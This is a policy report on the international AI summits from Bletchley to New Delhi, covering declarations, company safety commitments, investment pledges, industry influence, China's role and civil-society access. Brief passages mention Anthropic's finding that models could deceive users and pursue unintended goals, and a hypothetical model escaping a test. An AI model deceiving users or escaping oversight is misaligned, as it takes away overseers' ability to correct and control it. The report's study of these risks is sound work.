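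The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI projects that have already produced results. Each entry uses a standard format to list the project's outcomes, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for courtrooms in India. The tool should be fairly easy to adopt in many African countries, because it needs only modest resources and those countries share India's common-law tradition. Trials in Africa have begun.

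Of the summit's products, the Impact Commons comes closest to a measure of benefit. But it collects success stories, so a ministry cannot use it to learn how often similar projects fail. Singh and colleagues, whose institute contributed to the Commons, suggest adding projects that failed or harmed their users. They also warned in April 2026 that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without a permanent institution, stable funding, and people to check new entries and update old ones.

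The Trusted AI Commons is to be a shared library of tools for testing AI systems, including benchmarks, auditing methods and ways to reduce bias. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group is to meet twice a year, and contributors take part voluntarily. By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. As an example, CPPR says a government such as Nigeria's could use a shared benchmark to assess whether an AI system for public procurement is fair.

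This library was still at an early stage when the summit took place. The OECD, Mozilla, the UK AI Security Institute and other partners described the Commons as "upcoming" and invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026) says that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries, also planned to contribute. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* objected that technical tools are not enough, because countries also need suitable laws and institutions. Countries do need both, but a regulator would struggle to enforce a good law without any tests.

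The International Network of AI for Science Institutions is the vaguest of the four. It is meant to connect scientists in different regions and let participating institutions pool their AI research capabilities. IndiaAI lists a document on the network among the summit's outcomes, but the declaration does not name the network's members, coordinator or funding source.

About 90 countries endorsed the declaration's general aims, but far fewer had joined any one project, although the projects are voluntary too. The Trusted AI Commons had 22 countries behind it, and CPPR counted 24 for the principles on skills and 20 for an alliance on inclusion. Some governments may have lacked the staff to follow seven working groups, so a country's absence from a project does not prove that it was opposed.

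### What did the companies promise?

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February, and thirteen AI developers joined them. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. The seven foreign companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments on severe risks, but the four Indian developers had not, and they could join the New Delhi commitments without doing so.

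Under one commitment, the companies are to publish anonymised, aggregate data on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), the data should help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

The other commitment concerns languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. Companies would work with governments and local groups on datasets and benchmarks, but would keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods. During the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with Adalat AI, Karya and Digital Green.

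Anyone will be able to see whether a company has published usage data by the Geneva summit, but checking the data will be harder because the company holds the original records and decides how to group them. For languages, there is no required list, common test or minimum score, so a company could claim to have complied after adding one test in one language. Outsiders could judge progress if companies published results from the same test before and after improving a model. The Asia Group expected companies to report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct, but these reports would still be the companies' own accounts.

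Opinions differed on whether these were safety commitments. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo that the summit took "a very expansive view of what safety means", which included AI's effect on jobs. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

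Mohanty has a point, since the Seoul commitments did not cover employment data. But figures on who uses a chatbot at work do not measure whether it can help somebody make a weapon. Stuart Russell was more positive than Brakel. He considered it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

### What the investment totals include

Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and deep technology in India over the next two years. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported pledges of $250 billion for infrastructure and another $20 billion for deep technology.

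Two Indian conglomerates promised most of the money. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years for data centres and other infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable energy. Their combined $210 billion is more than the minister's total, but it is spread over a much longer period, so India cannot expect all of it within two years.

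Some of the other pledges had been made before or were not limited to India. Microsoft repeated its plan to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, including $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before. Google restated its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. The new deals were mostly smaller. Investors led by the American firm Blackstone agreed to put $600 million into Neysa, an Indian cloud company, and OpenAI became the first customer of a Tata data centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity. For comparison, Jett and Perlo noted that American technology giants expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone.

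The summit was probably not the main reason for many of these plans. India is one of the cheapest places in the world to build a data centre, and the government's latest budget had given a long tax holiday to cloud providers that use Indian facilities. The government was also buying computing power. By the time of the summit it had provided about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

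More data centres will also make the aims of the "planet" principle harder to meet. Singh and colleagues expect data centres to use about 3 per cent of India's electricity by 2030, up from less than 1 per cent in 2025, and most existing ones are in cities short of water. India endorsed the voluntary principles on efficient AI, but it has no national policy on building and running data centres. Developers can build one without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment.

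### Broad agreement on a general text

*The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, welcomed the support of rival powers and the attention to diffusion and open-source software, because long-term economic gains come from wide use of a technology. Singh and colleagues saw the number of endorsements as proof that a developing country could set the terms of a major negotiation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's tagline, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and doubted that any credible summit in the West would have used it.

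Critics focused on what the declaration left out. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Nolan noted that governments had called for fairer access without addressing the United States and China's control of about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of job losses, a serious matter for India, given its large technology workforce.

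Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, objected that the declaration offers no money or firm promises for open-source projects, which depend heavily on volunteers. They feared that poorer countries would build shared datasets in good faith and that the largest AI companies would use them without paying. They contrasted the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as the one between India and the United States, which do oblige governments to adapt their laws for commercial digital services.

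The critics are right about the text, and it probably won much of its support because it is so general. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States was on the list of endorsers the next day. But a stricter declaration would probably have lost some of the countries India most wanted to bring together. The Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons could still be useful to poorer countries if somebody pays to maintain them.

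## How far have AI companies shaped the summits?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic urged Rishi Sunak to lead an international summit before he announced one, and AI companies have taken part in every summit since. At Bletchley they attended closed sessions as guests. At Seoul they made the most detailed promises, and in Paris and New Delhi they also brought investment and exhibits. Each host depended on the companies, at first for their knowledge of the models and later for their money as well.

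### Whom the companies sent

The UK Government's official guest list for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 companies and industry bodies. They include the frontier developers, the chipmakers Nvidia and Graphcore, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the defence suppliers Palantir and Helsing. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Industry had a large share of a small meeting. Matt Clifford had planned for about 100 people, divided roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

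Several companies sent their most senior people to Bletchley. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all attended (Gill, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*). Meta sent Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister (O'Malley, *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, 2023). Access was narrower on the second day, when Sunak planned one session for a small group of governments and international bodies and another for companies at the forefront of AI (The National, *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit*, 2023). The statement on testing from that day lists only ten companies.

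At Seoul, company representatives spoke in the same session as heads of state. One of them was Lee Hae-jin, founder of the South Korean internet company Naver, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Naver also sent the head of its AI research centre to Bletchley and its chief executive, Choi Su-yeon, to Paris, as The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, Attends Paris AI Action Summit* reported.

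South Korea also had a text for companies that was separate from the Seoul commitments, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The copy in "The World and Japan" Database (2024) lists fourteen original members. Eight of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also accepted the Seoul commitments. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce and four South Korean companies (Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom). Cisco joined in August.

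In Paris, investors pledged large sums to France, and seven technology companies belonged to the governance working group. In New Delhi, Narendra Modi chaired a round table of chief executives. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke, and other companies showed their products to the public. Indian conglomerates, rather than frontier developers, made the largest investment pledges there.

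### Expertise and published policies

In 2023 governments had little expertise of their own on frontier models, so they consulted the people who built them. Before Bletchley, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper on how companies could develop such models safely. According to the paper, officials collaborated throughout with companies, research institutes, academics and civil society. After the summit, the new safety institute still needed developers to give it access to unreleased models. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that the British one worked as quickly as a start-up.

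Companies had more influence through the safety policies they published before governments had written any. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to set out theirs, and they did on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A separate UK Government table also includes Inflection.

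The British paper came out on the same day. One practice it described was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. The government acknowledged that several companies were already doing this. Anthropic had published its own version in September, and Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, explained to the delegates how it worked.

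Anthropic's policy sorted models into numbered safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Amodei put the models of 2023 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 once it became practically useful for catastrophic misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that non-state groups could not steal them, and ensure that the released version never gave out dangerous information about these weapons, even when leading experts tried to extract it.

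The Seoul commitments of May 2024 have the same basic design as the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew inspiration from those frameworks.

| Element | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Numbered levels, each with its own dangerous capabilities | Levels of dangerous capability that a company sets in advance | Severe-risk thresholds that each company sets |
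| Response | No release, and no training of more powerful models, until certain safeguards are in place | Slow or pause work until better safety mechanisms exist | In the extreme case, no development or release |
| Monitoring | Tests at regular intervals as the computing power used in training grows | A plan for which risks to monitor and whom to notify | Assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |

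The common text kept the conditional promise but left out Anthropic's specific requirements, such as the standard for a level 3 model. Sixteen very different companies could therefore accept it and fill in the details themselves. Anthropic benefited too, because its competitors were now promising to adopt a kind of policy it already had. In a review of its policy work that quarter, Anthropic had said it hoped its policy would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation. Amodei, however, credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit also on the Bletchley guest list, with first suggesting such policies.

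### Wording, investment and sponsorship

The companies' effect on the texts' exact wording is harder to trace. The UK government issued the Bletchley statement on testing as the outcome of a session that governments and companies attended together, so the companies at least had a chance to object to it. The Seoul commitments contain several phrases that protect a company's discretion, such as "if at all" and "as appropriate". The companies had an obvious interest in such phrases, but the published text does not show who proposed them.

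Investment can give companies influence even when nobody mentions it in a negotiation. The clearest example is from Britain, though it happened outside the summits. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, but had not passed such a law when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest the government may partly have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Peter Kyle, who had called for legal requirements after Bletchley, was now technology secretary. He said he was dealing with companies that outspent "our entire British state" on innovation, and that the government had to approach them with "a sense of statecraft" it had once reserved for other countries.

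A summit host has a similar problem, because it wants large investments to announce during the summit. France and India both publicised impressive totals. That does not prove they offered anything in return, and both governments already favoured rapid adoption of AI.

Companies have also provided venues and paid for projects. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Donelan, the minister in charge of it, spoke at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters, according to Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. She told technology executives that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Google and Salesforce later funded Current AI, which matters more because it could influence the foundation's choices for years.

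### Companies disagreed with one another

The companies pressed governments for different things. At Bletchley, Amodei described policies like Anthropic's as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped governments would take the best parts of each policy and turn them into rules for testing and auditing, with proper oversight.

Musk was less keen on new laws. He called the summit "timely" and said AI was potentially the most pressing existential risk, eNCA reported. But he told delegates that governments should not rush to legislate, according to two unnamed sources in Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*. He suggested that companies were better placed to find problems and could share what they learned with lawmakers. After the summit, Sunak held a public conversation with Musk, and Musk's platform,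 X, broadcast it. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a generally favourable commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, called the prime minister's decision to hold the conversation "silly".

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, disagreed with activists who wanted to pause the training of larger models. He saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size posed a catastrophic danger. But he told reporters at Bletchley that he did not rule out a pause, and that the industry would have to consider the question "very seriously" within the next five years or so.

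Perrigo also found the industry attendees divided over open models. Some thought the most powerful systems were too dangerous to release freely. Supporters of open source feared that a few companies would monopolise AI, and argued that openness would speed up safety research. At Seoul, Lee of Naver was also concerned about concentration. He said that a search engine lets people choose among results while a chatbot gives them a single answer, so safer AI would require a variety of models that respect each region's culture and values. His argument also suited Naver, a South Korean company that competes with much larger American ones.

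By November 2024 Amodei wanted more than voluntary policies. At an AI safety meeting that the US government hosted in San Francisco, outside the summit series, he said that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", according to The Edge Singapore. He added that governments had to be careful about how they did it.

Three months later he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". In its statement on Paris, Anthropic warned of chemical and biological misuse and of powerful systems acting autonomously. It also cited its own finding that models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after apparently harmless training. Altman spoke with similar urgency about superintelligence in New Delhi, but the commitments developers made that week concerned usage data and languages.

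### Did the industry capture the summits?

*Capture* means that an industry gains control of the process meant to restrain it. At Bletchley, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, alleged "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She predicted that if companies set the tone, even new regulation would strengthen their position. At the Paris summit, JD Vance expressed a similar suspicion of established companies, but he concluded that governments should regulate less, whereas Kak objected to rules that suited the companies.

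The promises provide some support for Kak. At the end of Bletchley, Sunak announced that companies would give governments early access to their models. But Perrigo pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed in June to give Britain "early or priority access". Sunak did not explain what had changed, or say whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to send questions to them. The Seoul commitments followed other non-binding promises that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had made at the White House the year before, according to B360's *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (2024).

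A company can also change a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy that Amodei had presented at Bletchley and gave up its unconditional promise to stop if safeguards fell short. Kak's organisation, the AI Now Institute, published a post about the change titled *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

Still, most of the companies that accepted the Seoul commitments were promising something new. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, but Ritchie and colleagues name only three developers whose existing frameworks influenced the text. Some of the sixteen had still not published one by the end of 2025.

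The lack of binding rules is weaker evidence that companies captured the summits than it seems. Officials at Bletchley did not try to agree on enforceable limits, but Britain had already rejected new laws for these models in a March 2023 white paper, two months before Sunak met the three chief executives. The European Union attended the same summits and heard from the same companies, yet it passed its AI Act in 2024, with rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which shows that governments could still make binding rules at home. Amodei's public support for mandatory testing did not persuade the hosts to put it on the agenda, and Anthropic could not keep severe risks at the centre of the Paris summit.

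Defenders of the companies' role also argue that a summit on frontier AI would achieve little without the companies, because they control the models and know most about how the models work. The UK government presented the Bletchley agreement on testing as a way to stop leaving judgements about safety to the companies alone. The companies' control and knowledge are a good reason to invite them, but do not explain why their cooperation had to be voluntary. President Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory in the same week as the Bletchley agreement.

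Voluntary promises can also help shape later laws. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the commitments companies made at the summits. The summits therefore did not prevent regulation, contrary to what a simple version of the capture argument would predict. Two of the paper's thirty authors worked for Google DeepMind, but most came from universities and research institutes.

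But the companies' ideas survived in the European code and in California's law on safety frameworks, since both still let developers set their own thresholds for severe risk. The companies have had more influence over how governments regulate frontier AI than over whether they do, and this part of Kak's warning has held up best.

Velasco and colleagues propose giving the companies a more permanent place. The leading developers would join a core group of countries in discussions of advanced AI, perhaps as observers if only states can be members. The countries would still set the agenda, and each host would have the final say over what its summit produced.

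## What part has China played?

China sent officials to all four summits. It endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the texts from Seoul. Meanwhile, it promoted the United Nations, and later a new organisation in Shanghai, as the right place to govern AI. In 2026 it began a separate dialogue with the United States.

### The British argument over the invitation

Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit at an awkward moment. In late August 2023, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years. He confirmed the invitation in September, the same month newspapers revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded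 one of the technology's leading countries.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him shortly before the summit to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. He said that inviting China might not have been easy, but it was "the right thing to do".

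Sunak had the better argument for this summit, though Truss raised a reasonable concern about how the Chinese state uses AI. A Chinese model that helped terrorists make a weapon would be dangerous to Britain whatever the two governments thought of each other's politics. Truss's objection applied more strongly to sharing the details of safety tests, which could reveal what a model can do or how to get around its safeguards.

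The British government compromised by admitting China to the general discussions and reserving some other sessions for allies. Ministers had said beforehand that China might not join sessions where "like-minded" countries worked together. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke in the opening session on the first day. He said that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI, and asked for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was also on the guest list.

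China joined the United States and Britain in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which described the dangers of AI, but had no part in their statement the next day on testing for those dangers. The declaration also offered something to China, and to other countries such as India and Kenya, because it welcomed "development-oriented approaches" that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

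### In the room at Seoul, but not on the lists

China took no part in the leaders' video session on 21 May 2024. It joined the ministers' discussions the next day but did not endorse their statement. China does not seem to have explained why in any detail. One likely reason is that the ministers were building on a declaration that American allies and partners had adopted the day before without China.

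Unwillingness to discuss AI risks is a less likely reason, because American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva on 14 May, a week before the summit, for their first government talks on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at their meeting in California in November 2023.

The Beijing company Zhipu accepted the Seoul commitments even though the Chinese government did not endorse the official texts. Eight months later, in January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its list of companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, because it believed Zhipu was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Making the same safety promises as OpenAI and Google evidently does little to reassure the US government about how a company's models will be used. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, accepted the commitments in February 2025.

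### A vice-premier in Paris and a holiday in New Delhi

China sent a much more senior delegation to Paris. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative and was present when JD Vance warned about authoritarian states. China endorsed the summit statement.

Chinese institutions also used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Unlike the British institute, the association began mainly as a way to represent China in discussions abroad. Its members do research on AI safety, so foreign experts gained a useful contact. But the association did not belong to the international network of safety institutes, which had held its first meeting in San Francisco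 three months earlier.

Few Chinese delegates came to New Delhi in February 2026. The usual explanation is that the Chinese New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit. This is convincing for companies and researchers, whose staff would have been at home with their families, but less so for the government, which could have sent another senior politician for a day or two if it had considered the meeting important enough. The low attendance did little to weaken China's position in the negotiations, because officials had already settled the substance of the declaration, which China endorsed along with the other signatories.

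### What China wants from global governance

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles, parts of which resemble the Bletchley Declaration. In it, China called for risk-based testing and assessment, and for developers to always keep AI under human control.

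Other parts concern power between states. China affirmed that every country has an equal right to develop AI, opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and objected to technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. The day before, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China. China also wanted countries to respect one another's sovereignty and laws. This protects its domestic rules, which require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

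The initiative favours discussing an international AI institution at the United Nations and giving developing countries a stronger voice. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. The UN suits China because every state has a vote there and many developing countries share its complaint about unequal access. Most of those countries also have their own reason to prefer the UN, because they were not invited to Bletchley.

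At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and presented the organisation as a complement to the UN. A permanent body would give China lasting influence over the agenda, which it could not have at the summits because each host sets its own. But an organisation that China proposes, hosts and probably helps to pay for would be less neutral than the UN, and creating it would be hard to reconcile with China's objection to rival groups.

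### The Chinese companies' own promises

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies accepted a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close links to the government. They included Zhipu, which is also one of the twenty Seoul signatories, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, which are not. The Chinese commitments therefore covered much more of the country's industry than the Seoul commitments did.

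In both texts, companies promised to assign staff to safety, use red-teaming, and publish information about their models' abilities and limitations. The Chinese companies also promised to protect data and computing infrastructure, and to study the safety of newer systems such as AI agents and robots.

They did not adopt the Seoul text's severe-risk thresholds or its promise to stop if safeguards fail. A Chinese signatory could therefore test a model carefully, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking a specific promise. The difference may matter less than it seems, since Seoul signatories also judge their own results and the Chinese government can order a company to withdraw a product. But outsiders have less to check a company against. The three Chinese companies that accepted both kinds of obligation at Seoul have a mixed record of publishing frameworks.

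### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

The Geneva talks of May 2024 do not seem to have led to a second round. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no regular channel for discussing other AI risks.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported plans for a formal dialogue and a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford University, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would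 achieve.

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language.

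A few days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term for AI and called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed on the new term.

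In these passages, neither government defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. An official would not know, for example, whether to report a model that escaped from a test but did no damage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A communication line is of little use if the officials at each end do not know or trust one another.

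Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Britain had left China out of the Bletchley session on testing models before release.

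Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. This repeats the language of his 2023 initiative. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

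Those two formulas are not equivalent, because an officer could approve an operation at the start and leave the choice of targets to a machine, which would satisfy the second but not the first. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents accepted. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

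The dialogue also depends on a difficult trade relationship. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department had helped write the rule. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit. Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations means that senior leaders take part and meetings are regular, but a dispute over chips could interrupt both the talks and the negotiations.

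It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The White House had promised another exchange "by November", while China had promised one "in November". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said both governments had confirmed it. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still expected the meeting that month and suggested that it discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. By then the two governments were arguing about an American warning to companies operating in China, though Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

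### Did the summits bring Washington and Beijing together?

Supporters of Sunak's invitation can argue that the summits gave China and the United States a rare shared forum. At Bletchley, Wu and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke in the same opening session at a time when their governments had no official talks on AI. China's endorsement also made it harder to dismiss the warning of catastrophic harm as a Western concern.

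After that, the summits did much less to bring the United States and China together. The two countries endorsed the same text only at Bletchley and New Delhi, and the New Delhi declaration contains no such warning. They agreed on the Geneva talks, the nuclear understanding and the incident channel at meetings between their presidents. Bletchley may have made the first of those meetings easier, since Biden and Xi met two weeks after the summit, but their officials had been preparing for it anyway.

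A less generous view is that China used the summits to gain standing while it built forums that suited it better. The timing fits this view, as China published its governance initiative just before Bletchley, launched its safety association in Paris and proposed its own world AI organisation five months later. It also sent its most senior delegation to Paris, where the American refusal to sign the summit statement made China look more cooperative than the United States.

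This view explains more of China's behaviour, but it does not show that China's concern about AI risks is insincere. Britain, France and India also used the summits to raise their standing, and they could set the agenda when they hosted. China has never hosted, and Britain and South Korea kept it out of some of the most important sessions. A government in that position would have good reason to look for other forums even if it took the dangers seriously.

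## Who has been in the room, and who has been left out?

Britain invited China to Bletchley Park but left out most of the world's governments, and British trade unions complained that they had no proper place there either. Later hosts let in far more people. But officials negotiate the declaration in the weeks before a summit, so guests can attend, and even speak from the main stage, without any chance of changing it.

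### The open letter of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak that called the event a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the main supporters. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories also included Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the British government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

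In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories demanded that the communities most exposed to harm from AI have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They also wanted governments to deal with harms already happening, such as workers fired by algorithms, loan applicants judged by postcode, police forces relying on discredited crime predictions, and artists squeezed out by large technology companies. They argued that solving these problems would also prepare governments for future risks. They did not ask for a particular law or number of seats, so a host would find it hard to know when it had done enough.

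Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, who organised the summit, attributed the short guest list to the size of the venue. That explains the number of guests but not who was chosen. Clifford had planned to give academics and civil society a large share of the places, and the letter's complaint was of "selective and limited" involvement, not a complete ban. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, was among the few critics who attended.

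Those critics could speak on the first day, but by then the governments had finished the declaration. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, argues that civil society groups, although few, visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions. This was a modest success, because Britain issued the summary in the chair's name and no other government had to agree with it. Civil society organisations are not among the participants in the second day's statement on testing.

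Most groups had no way into the negotiations and had to speak at events outside the summit. A series of public events called the AI Fringe ran alongside it and included a People's Panel of ordinary citizens. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* describes the Fringe as a platform for all communities, including those that such discussions had historically neglected. The letter's organisers also spoke at a forum in London the day before the summit.

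### A public consultation before Paris

France sought opinions through two consultations between September and December 2024 to prepare for the Paris summit. Five organisations held them: Make.org, which organises online consultations; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; the French Digital Council; and research centres at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure.

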